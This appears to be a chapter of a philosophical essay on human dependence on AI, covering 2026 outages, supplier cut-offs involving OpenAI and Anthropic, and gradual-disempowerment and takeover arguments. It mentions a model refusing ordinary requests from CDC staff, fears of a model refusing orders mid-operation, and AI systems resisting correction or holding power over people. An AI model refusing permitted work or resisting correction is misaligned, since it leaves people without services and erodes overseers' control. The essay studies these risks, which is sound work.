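E. M. Forster imagined the extreme case in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They come to worship it, and nobody understands all of it any more. The Machine wears out without ever seeking power over them. When the music develops faults, people complain, then get used to them. The part that repairs the Machine also breaks down, so nothing can fix the rest. When the Machine stops, the people underground die. But some humans have survived on the surface, so even this disaster may fall short of an existential catastrophe.

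The outages of November 2026 were far from an existential catastrophe. The longest of the five lasted about a day, and Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. An outage would need at least four further conditions to cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

1. It would have to stop the systems that keep people alive, such as power, water and food supply, almost everywhere at once.
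2. It would have to last longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine.
3. Nobody could be able to restart the systems, because the necessary skills had gone or because the repair tools depended on whatever had failed.
4. Hardly anyone could be able to live without those systems, or the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild.

Dependence on shared AI could make the first three more likely. If power companies in many countries relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all, and engineers who had never run a grid by hand would take longer to restore it. The fourth is much harder to satisfy because many farming communities use few computers, so an outage alone is very unlikely to cause extinction. Some Americans did respond to the November outages by panic-buying food, water and batteries, but the outages were too short and too limited to properly test Dennett's fear that an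 internet crash could destroy society in a few days.

A more plausible path is an outage during another disaster. A country fighting a pandemic or a war might cope until its hospitals or communications also failed. Dependence on AI would then be an existential risk factor, and the two worries would be causally linked, though how much dependence would add to the danger is unknown. It is easier to show that the worries are logically independent, because a faulty router can cause all the harms described here without any AI seeking control.

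Many of the practical remedies also don't depend on the takeover premise. In the same Daily Sabah report, Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, called for staged updates, tested ways to reverse them and manual fallbacks. One of Venkatesan's proposals would help with both problems. He wants every AI agent checked, before it is switched on, to make sure it will stop and hand over to a person when something goes wrong. That gives people some practice at taking back control, though not from a system that resists.

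The first official responses emphasised new equipment more than manual alternatives. Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA to $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats during the outage and still struggled to understand the fault clearly. The company now plans to have AI agents help them analyse the data, which could shorten the next outage considerably. But if engineers come to need the agents to find faults, they will also need a way to work when a fault disables the agents.

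## When a supplier cuts off access: dependence on another's power

A supplier can withdraw a working AI system on purpose. An outage is usually an accident, and everyone involved wants the service back, but after a deliberate withdrawal the customer has to change someone's mind to regain access. In 2026 OpenAI threatened to cut off users of a coding tool. In a second dispute, between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, the customers' own government gave the order to stop.

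### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor is an editor in which programmers write code with help from several companies' AI models. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's rival xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

In the announcement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also wanted to be sure how customers would use Astra, its next model. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract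 provided for, 76 days, but said it would not supply any future models.

For most programmers the loss would have been small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could have picked another company's model, paid OpenAI directly and connected their own account to Cursor, or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that a personal account would not restore some of the most convenient features, which need Cursor's own connection to the models. Losing those features would have been inconvenient, but probably few programmers depended on OpenAI's models in Cursor so much that their work would have stopped without them.

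The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but the companies have given no details, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic mentions speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, but says nothing confirms it.

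### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much they had built on it. The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. Contractors put Claude into products they sold to the government, and in July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

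That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it believed Claude was not safe for either. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the Department did with the model.

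On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

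The supplier therefore did not cut anyone off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another company. Agencies that had no part in the quarrel lost Claude because the president told them to stop using it. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* lists several of their responses, based on court papers. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, ended its agreement with Anthropic the same day. The health department disabled Claude, the Treasury announced it would stop using it, and the State Department switched its chatbot to OpenAI's technology.

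The State Department switched within days, which suggests that its chatbot used Claude without depending on it, although the speed is weak evidence of how well the replacement worked. The Defense Department moved more slowly. It cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude, but required Anthropic to keep providing the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An organisation that depended on Claude would need such a period, but one that was only being cautious might ask for it too.

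In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel ban under a different law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted the Department's fear of deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and did not think the law applied only if Anthropic meant harm. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In the meantime, contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their government contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation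 Upheld* (2026).

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not guarantee that an agency gets its old system back. The California court said the Department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The law can protect a company from unlawful punishment and still leave an office without the product it had arranged its work around.

### Winner on dependence and interdependence

The relationship between suppliers and customers is often unequal. A household needs the electricity network, for example, but losing one household would barely affect the network. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner objects that calling suppliers and customers "interdependent", as people often do, conceals this inequality. He calls the one-sided need dependence, and keeps "interdependence" for cases where each side needs the other.

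A single programmer depends on OpenAI in the same way the household depends on the network. SpaceX had more bargaining power because it owned a popular tool through which OpenAI could reach many programmers. The programmers benefited from the December bargain but had no say in it. Customers can sometimes make a supplier notice them by acting together, as GPT-4o users did when OpenAI withdrew that model. Winner's distinction therefore applies best to customers acting alone.

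Anthropic and the Defense Department came closer to depending on each other. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". But mutual need between two large organisations does not protect the people who depend on them. For example, a contractor that had built a product on Claude relied on both organisations but had no influence over either.

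### Freedom and unused power

Cursor's programmers kept nearly everything they had, so it is not obvious what they had to complain about. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an answer in *Republicanism* (1997), which revives a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because the slave can act only as long as the master remains well disposed. If freedom were just the absence of interference, that slave would count as free.

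He calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere in the other's choices.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account.
3. The choices are ones that the other would otherwise be in a position to make.

OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract provided for, then extended access when the time ran out. This was considerate, but the programmers had no right to the notice or the extension. On Pettit's account, they were exposed to OpenAI's power throughout the autumn, whether or not it used that power. Their case was mild compared with slavery, since a programmer could leave Cursor in an afternoon. Domination comes in degrees, and it is worse when the choices affected matter more and leaving is harder.

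The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, a 1 percent chance that a supplier will cut a customer off would barely affect the customer's freedom. Pettit replies that people can lower the chance of interference by flattering the powerful, which makes them safer but not free. Seventeen former national security officials gave a similar warning in a brief supporting Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they fear that AI developers will stop adopting safeguards in case the Department punishes them too. If developers do stop, the Department might not need to punish anyone else.

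Carter and Kramer can also explain this example, because such a developer has lost the option of keeping both its safeguards and its contracts. Their real disagreement with Pettit is over cases where the powerful would leave someone alone whatever that person did. Pettit still sees a loss of freedom there, while his critics see almost none. Someone who shares the critics' view can worry about suppliers, but needs evidence that a cut-off is likely.

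Jonne Maas applies Pettit's idea to AI in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022). Maas distinguishes a system's developers, the users who deploy it (such as a public office), and the end-users who need it to reach their own goals. End-users depend on the other two groups, which gives those groups power over them. Maas calls this domination when nobody can hold the developers and users to account. The Dutch parents who could not find out why their benefits had stopped fit this description closely. Maas proposes outside audits and systems whose decisions people can contest.

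James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad reach a similar conclusion about drivers and couriers who get their work through an app. They argue that the algorithms that assign jobs help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. In Maas's account too, the power belongs to people and organisations. OpenAI's executives could have cut off Cursor, and the president could have banned Claude, even if the software, like a spreadsheet, had no goals of its own. The worry about suppliers therefore doesn't depend on the takeover premise.

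The government's supporters used similar reasoning. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the Department in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Pettit would recognise the point that power can be a problem even when it isn't used, but his theory is about people's freedom, and he worries about states at least as much as companies. A government's power to shut a critic out of a whole market also needs checking.

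### Do competition and contracts protect customers?

One objection is that suppliers have much less unchecked power than this suggests. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that competitive markets protect people from domination by letting them take their business elsewhere. Cursor's users had several other models to choose from, and the contract restricted when OpenAI could cancel.

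Competition protects a customer who can leave quickly and cheaply. The political theorist Frank Lovett defines domination so that it gets worse as it becomes harder to leave. Much of the difficulty is often the time it takes to switch. If a customer needs *T* days to move to another system and gets only *N* days' notice, it has no system for *T* − *N* days. For most Cursor users *T* was close to zero, so 76 days' notice was ample.

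Replacing a supplier can take longer for classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received the security clearance to support secret projects. If a replacement had to start the same process, six months' notice would leave an agency without a supplier for a year. Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from", so the Department may have avoided this gap, but a smaller country with one approved supplier might not.

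Contracts mainly help the parties who sign them. Cursor's users had not signed the agreement between OpenAI and Cursor, which gave OpenAI the right to leave. A contract can also fail to protect a party that signed it when the other side is powerful enough, as Anthropic found when it tried to keep two restrictions that the Department had previously accepted. The objection is convincing for programmers choosing between models, but much weaker for an office that cannot switch suppliers in time or for people whose access depends on someone else's contract.

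The obvious remedies are longer notice, a second supplier ready to take over, and a right to keep the service running while a dispute is settled. None of them requires research into AI systems' goals. But reducing a supplier's power can also remove a safeguard. Anthropic used its power to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Carlsmith thinks automated infrastructure would help an AI system that sought power, and autonomous weapons would presumably help it more. A military that no longer had to follow its supplier's conditions might therefore depend less on a private company but make an AI takeover more dangerous. Congress could avoid this trade-off by writing limits like Anthropic's into law, so that neither a company nor a defense secretary could drop them alone.

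### Can an AI system dominate people?

A second objection is that Pettit's account could also apply to AI systems themselves. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2024), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies it to systems far more intelligent than humans. He argues that even if such systems were kind, people would live at their mercy, like the pets of considerate owners. If AI systems come to exercise their own discretion, the concern about companies' power extends to the systems' power, which seems to bring back the question of AI takeover.

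On Sparrow's argument, people could end up dominated by machines to which they had willingly handed everything over. It does not matter whether the machines sought that power, so the argument does not depend on the premise that AI will take over. Someone who thinks machines will never have discretion of their own can reject Sparrow's conclusion and still object to the power of suppliers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether something that is not an agent can dominate anyone. Pettit says that only an agent, such as a person or a corporation, can dominate others, not a mere system or network. Without this limit, a storm that closed a road would dominate travellers, and oppression would be hard to tell from bad luck. On Pettit's view, the faulty network that grounded American flights in November did not dominate anyone.

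The political theorist William Clare Roberts defends the opposite view in *Marx's Inferno* (2017). He reads Marx as saying that markets dominate people impersonally, because everyone is subject to prices that nobody in particular sets. On this view, a network of AI systems could dominate people by setting terms they had to accept, even if no system was an agent and no company controlled the result.

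Pettit's rule does not clearly exclude AI systems either. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List describe an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has aims and acts on them, and their first example is a simple robot. Many AI systems in 2026 plausibly meet that standard. But Pettit also thinks interference must be intentional, or at least something the agent can be blamed for, and it is much less clear that anyone can sensibly blame a language model.

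Claude's refusals are a borderline case. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nobody at Anthropic chose the individual refusals, but the company had trained the model and could change how the agency used it, so the power was still largely Anthropic's. Claude Gov is harder to classify, because Anthropic cannot access the model once the Department has installed it. The appeals court thought Anthropic had enough influence because it trained the model and could offer updates. If Claude Gov refused an order in a way that Anthropic had neither intended nor foreseen, Pettit would have to treat the model as an agent or the refusal as bad luck. Marx, as Roberts reads him, could call the refusal domination without settling whether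 the model is an agent.

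## Gradual disempowerment: dependence as an existential risk without a takeover

On Roberts's reading of Marx, people can lose power to an arrangement that nobody runs. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that this could slowly happen to all of humanity as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. If the hypothesis is right, dependence on AI could end in an existential catastrophe without any machine trying to take over. That possibility is the main objection to treating dependence and existential risk as separate concerns.

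### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims.

1. Governments, markets and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to work at all.
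3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Trouble in one system can make the others worse. A rich company, for example, can lobby for rules that make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps not even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

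The usual worry about dependence is that an institution needs its AI, as a hospital does when it relies on a scan reader, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people are in danger when institutions no longer need them. The two often happen together, as when a benefit office replaces its clerks with software and comes to need the software instead. However, a remedy for one may not help with the other. A hospital that kept trained staff in reserve would be safer in an outage, but staff who hardly ever worked could not achieve much by striking.

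People matter to the economy as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 percent of US output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Companies pay people, who spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and unless they had another income, companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

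The labour share stayed stable through a century of automation, which is some evidence against this argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI could eventually do both. The argument therefore depends on very capable AI, as Carlsmith's does, though not on AI that seeks power. An agency can become dependent on a phone menu, but a whole population would become unnecessary only if AI could do nearly every job.

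Culture has depended on people to carry its ideas. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an idea going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading, for entertainment.

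### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The argument is easiest to follow in the case of the state. With some details filled in, it goes like this:

1. Companies replace most of their workers with AI. Taxes on wages shrink, and the government lives mainly on taxes on AI profits.
2. Educating people and keeping them healthy used to pay for itself through the taxes they later paid. Now it is mostly a cost, and the government gains more by looking after the AI companies.
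3. The government automates its army and police. Human soldiers might have refused to fire on a crowd, but automated forces obey, and automated surveillance helps to break up protests before they grow.
4. AI systems draft laws, advise ministers and run public offices. Elections continue, but politicians approve proposals that neither they nor the voters can follow.
5. Most citizens live on payments from the state. They have no work to withhold and pay little tax, so a government that wants to cut the payments or ignore an election has less to fear from them.

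Each of these steps can happen without an AI system that has ambitions of its own, because companies want lower costs, generals want reliable forces, and ministers want to keep up with rival countries.

The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, so such income need not destroy working democratic institutions. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what happens when a government needs very few people.

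Pensioners are also a difficulty for the argument. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have allies in the workers who expect to grow old themselves and the human officials who count the votes, and that a whole population without work would have neither.

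The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion but thinks taxes matter less than it suggests, because ordinary people already have little influence over governments. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says it matters more that those in power need people to do the work. If he is right, the automation of work would be a more important warning sign than a change in where taxes come from.

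The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this protects people from economic harm by making them depend on the state, just when the state has less reason to care about them. Letting the state protect people from harmful AI-made content would similarly give it power over what they read and watch.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also points out that one system's influence on another can do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's opposition. This shows that people can correct a system after money has distorted it, at least while they can vote and their governments still need them.

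### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that could look prosperous while people lost control of it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes one that collapses. Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns what she calls decisive catastrophes, such as a superintelligent system abruptly destroying humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up.

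Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then AI runs city services and household devices. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust anyone. Small errors in AI systems grow worse in the confusion and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

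Much of this scenario has little to do with dependence. Propaganda and surveillance would be dangerous even in a society that could easily manage without AI. Dependence matters mostly after the attack, because a city whose services run on AI has trouble coping when the power and the AI fail together.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but economies and supply chains mostly recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. She also says there is no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophes less plausible than decisive ones. Even if that is true, both could be unlikely. She recognises that her hypothesis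 still needs testing with simulations.

She argues more generally that people should stop sorting AI risks into social ones, such as discrimination, and existential ones, because social risks can add up to an existential catastrophe. She recommends monitoring harms across many sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, and controlling the most advanced AI centrally.

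In both accounts, dependence on AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without a takeover. Someone who is certain that machines will never seek power can reject Carlsmith's argument, but that certainty doesn't justify assuming that the harms of dependence will stay local or temporary.

### What people would lose

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, some much worse than others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings. He writes about AI systems that seize power and deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. But his distinctions also help with understanding gradual disempowerment, as the examples in the last column show.

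| Form | What people lose | A gradual example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate AI power over them | Automated police enforce rules that nobody can challenge |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends | AI-run companies outbid households for land and energy |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over how civilisation develops | Parliaments approve laws that only AI systems understand |

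People could suffer one of these without the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In Bales's terms, this is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the states around them. In "absolute" disempowerment, people also struggle to get necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

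Whether the comfortable version is a catastrophe depends on what one values. For Kulveit and colleagues, humanity would lose enormous potential if it could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review imagined people living like housecats, mostly cared for by much more powerful creatures, and thought this future acceptable. A person who cares only about comfort could agree, but someone who thinks, as Pettit does, that people are unfree even under a kind master could not.

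Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, but a similar point applies when people hand power to them. As long as companies, armies and governments need large numbers of people for something, those people can bargain. If every office used AI but humans still did half of the essential work, the economy would depend on AI, but nobody would be disempowered in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

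### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows or reverses the process, and that they treat technology as though it developed by itself while people watched.

Jedlička thinks people are much more likely to fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers' unions have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, and groups that have lost jobs or independence because of it. He also expects countries to follow different paths, because the United States, the European Union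 and China have such different laws and institutions. That makes a worldwide, permanent loss of control less likely.

Jedlička calls one form of resistance a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be false because people believed it and acted to prevent it.

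His criticism of the emphasis is fair, but he overstates the details. Kasirzadeh's account allows for local recoveries, and she argues in part that society's capacity to correct itself wears out. Kulveit and colleagues directly ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't, and that companies enriched by AI will spend money to persuade governments and the public.

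"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that variety between countries helps only if the careful ones can remain independent of the others. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence might become weaker than its rivals. The world's most powerful economies could then be the ones in which people had the least say.

Resisting automation would presumably be harder once employers needed almost no workers. Striking writers had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts, and the machine-breakers of the 1810s failed to stop the power loom even though their employers still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If wages follow this path, people will feel best off during the years when they could most easily change course.

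Jedlička could reply that people respond to what they expect as well as to what they earn today. Writers, for example, demanded protection from AI before it had replaced many of them. But he admits that a gradual loss of influence could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control permanently. His argument makes an uninterrupted loss of influence less likely, but it does not establish who would win a conflict.

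### Would aligned AI prevent the drift?

Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could happen even if every AI system did what its user wanted. A company's system could cut costs as instructed and a ministry's could speed up decisions as instructed, and together they could still leave most people without work or influence. Mowshowitz calls this the "Phase 2" problem. Once people have made AI systems safe and obedient in Phase 1, they have to live with the results of everyone using such systems to compete.

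One commenter on his review argued that "corrigible" AI, which accepts correction from its user, would solve the problem in both phases. The commenter thought of such a system as part of the user, more like a prosthetic leg than a sedan chair carried by other people, and expected it to make people more capable instead of replacing them.

One of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might find cleverer threats and more reasons to distrust one another. In the author's second example, monkeys own a valuable forest beside a human city, and some have honest human lawyers. The lawyers serve clients who produce little, so they slowly fall behind humans who work for themselves,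 and rising costs eventually force the monkeys to sell. The author was not certain of the conclusion, and said it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

Nobody knows the answer to that question, but the prosthetic leg is a misleading comparison for most workers because a leg doesn't compete with its owner for a job. If AI can do all of an accountant's work, an accountant with a loyal AI would still have little to offer employers or clients. Loyal AI would help more in politics. It could explain a complicated bill to voters or tell them early that their influence was shrinking, which would make Jedlička's kind of resistance easier to organise. The benefit would depend on whose instructions the most powerful systems followed, since a system loyal to a company would protect the public only as far as the company wanted.

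### Does a permanent loss need a takeover?

A loss of influence is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost their influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. The paper states that dependence does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

The second condition is very hard to meet. Suppose people who have lost control have a 20 percent chance of regaining it each decade. The chance that they are still powerless after a century is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. After five centuries it is about 1 in 70,000. Such a loss of control could ruin the lives of several generations, but it would almost certainly end.

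Now suppose that the chance of recovery starts at 20 percent but halves every decade, because people own less, know less and face better surveillance. The chance of remaining powerless is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that Kulveit and colleagues have to establish both that people will lose influence and that their chance of recovering it will keep shrinking quickly. If Jedlička is right that grievances build up and people organise, the chance of recovery could instead stay steady or rise.

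Loss of skill is one reason human influence might shrink. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions which devote all their resources to visible crises lose the experts who could plan ahead, and then can't justify the cost of replacing them when AI already does the work. In his simulations, human capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall below the threshold for recovery, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. This is weak evidence, because a simulation can show how quickly a model institution reaches a threshold but not whether real institutions have one. People can also relearn a skill within a generation, and obedient AI systems could teach them, so the loss would be permanent only if something stopped people from relearning.

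Competition might keep AI in charge even if no machine resisted a return to human control. If any country that returned decisions to humans would fall behind its rivals, all of them might leave AI in charge even though they would all prefer to change. It is harder to believe that this would last forever, because rivalries end, and a treaty or a single dominant power could remove the pressure.

People who benefited from the arrangement could also defend it, using obedient machines against everyone else. This would not involve the takeover premise, because the machines would be following human orders, and it would not be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, because a few humans would still shape civilisation. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's review said that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if one billionaire ruled the Earth with AI after killing nearly everyone else. That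 is a very strange use of "humanity's potential", and a second commenter found it disgusting. A tyranny that lasted for ever would be a permanent and drastic loss for humanity by any ordinary standard, but it would have to survive every quarrel among the rulers and their heirs.

Extinction is permanent whatever causes it. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen if AI-run businesses gradually outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. But hungry people would try to take what they needed, so extinction would require something to stop them. If human owners gave the orders, the result would be the tyranny again, at least until the owners themselves could no longer afford to live.

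If no human gave the orders, the systems guarding the land and energy would be holding power over people against their wishes. In the most extreme future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-powered states pursue their own survival and power and treat people as threats to manage. This is very close to the takeover premise, except that an institution made up of AI systems replaces the single scheming machine. The systems would be fighting to keep power that people had originally handed to them.

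Gradual disempowerment can therefore start without a takeover, and could do enormous damage without one. It could even become permanent through endless competition or an unbroken human tyranny, but each would require conditions that have never held for long to hold indefinitely. A lasting loss of control is easier to explain if the AI systems themselves resist correction. This gives an advantage to Leonard Dung's *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, which starts from the premise that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. People who had lost control to such a system could not simply take it back. Institutions can also find it hard to withdraw a system that doesn't resist, but difficulty that lasts months or years is far from permanent.

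### Harms that need no link to extinction

Even if gradual disempowerment is a real danger, most of the harm from dependence will be on a much smaller scale. For example, the Dutch parents who lost their homes after false accusations of fraud had a serious complaint that had nothing to do with the future of humanity. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that the existential concern arises when people permanently lose the means to change their arrangements, not whenever AI does a job that a person used to do.

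Defending every fallback as protection against extinction also has practical drawbacks. One hospital's backup system hardly changes humanity's prospects, so if only extinction counted, funders would almost always choose research on the goals of AI systems over the backup. A hospital should keep the backup because patients may need it next winter. Justifying it with a disputed hypothesis would also give managers who reject that hypothesis an excuse to cut the backup.

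The hypothesis is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that, even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. It also warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping point as an open question. Without a clear definition, nobody can say whether, or how much, one automated benefit office contributes to the danger.

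But considering each institution only by itself also misses some harms. The people running an automated office will notice if its service breaks down, but they will not notice that citizens as a whole have lost a little bargaining power. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change is apt because each factory's emissions can look harmless on their own.

Governments therefore have a reason to track society's total dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose limits on AI systems owning assets, taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries would gain by evading them. They say that nobody yet has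 a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe that people can intervene now.

Few of these measures would help a hospital whose AI scan reader failed overnight. Having a specialist on call would help the hospital, but it would do nothing about a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes. Requiring humans to make certain critical decisions could help in both cases, if those people kept enough skill to disagree with the AI.

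## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: how reliance makes a system hard to switch off

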